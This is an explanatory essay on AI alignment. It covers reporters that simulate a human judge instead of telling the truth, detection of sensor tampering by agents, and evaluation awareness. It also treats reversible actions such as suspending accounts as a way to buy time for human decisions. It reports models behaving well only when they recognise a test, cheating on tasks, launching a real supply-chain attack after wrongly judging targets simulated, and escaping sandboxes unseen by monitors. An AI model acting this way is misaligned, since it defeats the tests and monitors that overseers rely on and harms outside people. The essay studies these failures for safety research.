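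Two reporters fit the training data. The direct translator reports what the predictor has learned, and the human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would believe. They give the same answer whenever that person would be right, and the developer can reliably label only those cases.

Suppose a diversification method finds both reporters, so coverage is not a problem. The developer looks for a case where they disagree, as in active querying, and finds one in which the thief has fooled the camera. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. The person checks the footage, sees a diamond and labels the case "safe", so the developer keeps the human simulator.

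More labels would make this worse. An expert who makes random mistakes is still right on average, but a person who relies on the footage is wrong in exactly the cases that distinguish the reporters. If s falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the overall probability of failure rises from 0.32 to 0.96.

The disagreement is still useful if the developer treats it as a reason to investigate. Someone could open the vault, and one such check might be enough to identify the direct translator. This requires better evidence than the footage, and such evidence may not exist for a question such as whether a complicated plan will do harm in ten years.

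### Choosing without a judge

The developer may be able to choose a reading without a person's label if the readings can disagree in only one direction. Daniels and colleagues used this idea in a test of measurement tampering, in which an agent interferes with sensors to make a bad outcome look good.

The test includes trusted cases, where all the measurements are accurate, and harder, untrusted cases, where the agent may have tampered with the measurements. The readings "the outcome was good" and "all the measurements look good" fit the trusted cases equally well. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones among the untrusted cases.

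Daniels and colleagues used two datasets from an earlier benchmark, one about a diamond in a vault and one made of generated stories. They tested ACE and DivDis with small language models of 350 million and one billion parameters. Both methods received the trusted cases with labels and the untrusted cases without labels or measurements.

In these datasets, the agent never tampers when the outcome is good. The two readings therefore disagree only when the measurements look good and the outcome is bad, so the team trained ACE to produce only that kind of disagreement. The team also knew to use the head that labels the disputed cases "bad", because that head is meant to follow the real outcome.

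Each method's score was how often it would rank a random real success above a random fake one. ACE came within 0.01 of the best method on the vault dataset. On the stories, it clearly beat two simple baselines, one trained only on the trusted cases and one that predicted whether all the measurements would look good. DivDis also beat both baselines but scored lower than ACE, especially on the stories.

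The best method on both datasets was a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It scored 0.985 on the vault dataset and 0.961 on the stories. It learned to separate the trusted cases from untrusted cases in which the measurements contradicted one another, a sign that the agent had tampered with only some of the measurements.

ACE and DivDis did not use these contradictions, so Daniels and colleagues suggest that the two methods might be useful against an agent skilled enough to leave no failed attempts. That is plausible, but these datasets contained failed attempts, so the test doesn't show how the methods would compare without them. ACE also had a favourable setting, because its lower bound on disagreement, 0.1, was close to the actual share of fakes among the untrusted cases, about 10%.

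The one-way rule would be unreliable if sensors could also make a good outcome look bad, for example by breaking down. The readings would then disagree in both directions, and the developer would again need a way to find out what had really happened.

### Systems that pass every test

A case that distinguishes the readings may also never appear before deployment. Suppose an AI system follows either "behave well" or "behave well whenever this might be a test". If it recognises every test, it will behave well in all of them under either reading.

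How much the tests reveal depends on how many of them the system fails to recognise. Suppose that the two readings are equally likely at the start, and that a system following the second one misbehaves in every test it doesn't recognise. If it recognises each test independently with probability r, it passes all of n tests with probability rⁿ. After n passes, the probability that the system follows the second reading is

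rⁿ / (1 + rⁿ).

| Probability of recognising each test | Probability of the second reading after 50 passes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 38% |
| 100% | 50% |

Fifty passes are strong evidence if the system misses one test in ten. They are no evidence at all if it misses none.

Armstrong's reply to the blockchain example is weaker for a trained system than for a person, whose preferences have no obvious reason to reverse when a blockchain reaches a certain length. Training scores only what a system does during training, so it doesn't penalize a rule that changes afterwards. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model might deliberately behave differently in tests to improve its chances of deployment or to avoid further training that would change it.

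Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reported that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening.

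A model can consider that it may be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which used tools for examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the audit linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse.

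In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, and a false description had the opposite effect to a true one. In these cases, the models' beliefs about the purpose of a test seem to have mattered more than whether they knew it was a test.

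*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), which reports a small experiment by the writer peralice, found a different pattern in one of Anthropic's newer models. On a task that tempted it to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version only from 57% to 53%. Peralice tested a single environment and calls the work very tentative, but the result is what we would expect from a model that follows the reading "behave well when tested".

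A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, against real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

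The system also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A developer therefore can't rely on asking a system which reading it follows. The difference between the two readings may only be visible in records of real use, like those that Hsu and Arnesen compared with evaluations, and by then some harm may already have occurred.

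### When a later failure is easier to handle

These problems don't make it safer to choose a reading early. The judge who can't tell two reporters apart would also have labelled the training data for a single one. A system that recognises every test would pass them whether or not the developer had considered other readings. Waiting helps only if it gives people a chance to act that they would not otherwise have had.

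Waiting to choose can help even when the set leaves out the intended reading, because a person may see that every candidate is wrong and reject them all. In the opening calculation, incomplete sets account for 0.20 of the 0.32 probability of failure. If the developer recognised nine out of ten such sets as inadequate and stopped, 0.18 of the 0.20 would become the probability of a delayed release instead. The probability of releasing a system that goes on to fail would fall to about 0.14. But a judge who could be fooled by the vault's camera might approve a bad set.

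Disagreement between readings can also warn the developer before the system acts. The developer can run two heads on a new input and compare their answers, without relying on the system to report its own uncertainty. The comparison doesn't help when both heads make the same error or when nobody has time to respond.

Reversible actions provide some of that time. Suppose a company asks an assistant to "clear out the old accounts", and the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that the company wants inactive accounts deleted and a 10% chance that it wants them kept. The correct outcome is worth 10, wrongly keeping the accounts is worth 0, and wrongly deleting them is worth −100.

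Deleting the accounts now has an average payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and keeping them permanently has one of 1. The assistant could instead suspend the accounts for a month, at a cost of 1, and let someone decide once the owners have had time to complain. If that person is right with probability s under either reading, the average payoff is

0.9 × 10s + 0.1 × [10s − 100(1 − s)] − 1 = 20s − 11.

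This is 8 if s is 0.95. Suspending the accounts is better than keeping them permanently as long as s is above 0.6.

Waiting a month helps because the owners' complaints provide new information. If the owners never learned of the suspension, they wouldn't complain, and the person deciding would know no more than before. The evidence also has to come from a source the system can't control. Reviewing the vault's footage again doesn't help if the thief's picture is still in front of the camera.

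Monitoring can provide such evidence, but recent models have become better at avoiding it. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 with its usual safeguards removed escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15%. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

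The system must also leave the waiting period in place. The argument about fully updated deference is that a capable system might resist correction because it expects to learn what people want by itself. In the company's case, an assistant that lifted the suspension and deleted the accounts after a week would take away the owners' remaining time to object.

Waiting can also cost too much. With s at 0.95, the company should stop using suspension once a month of it costs more than 8. If the accounts belonged to hospital staff who needed them to see patients' records, the cost could exceed 8 within hours.
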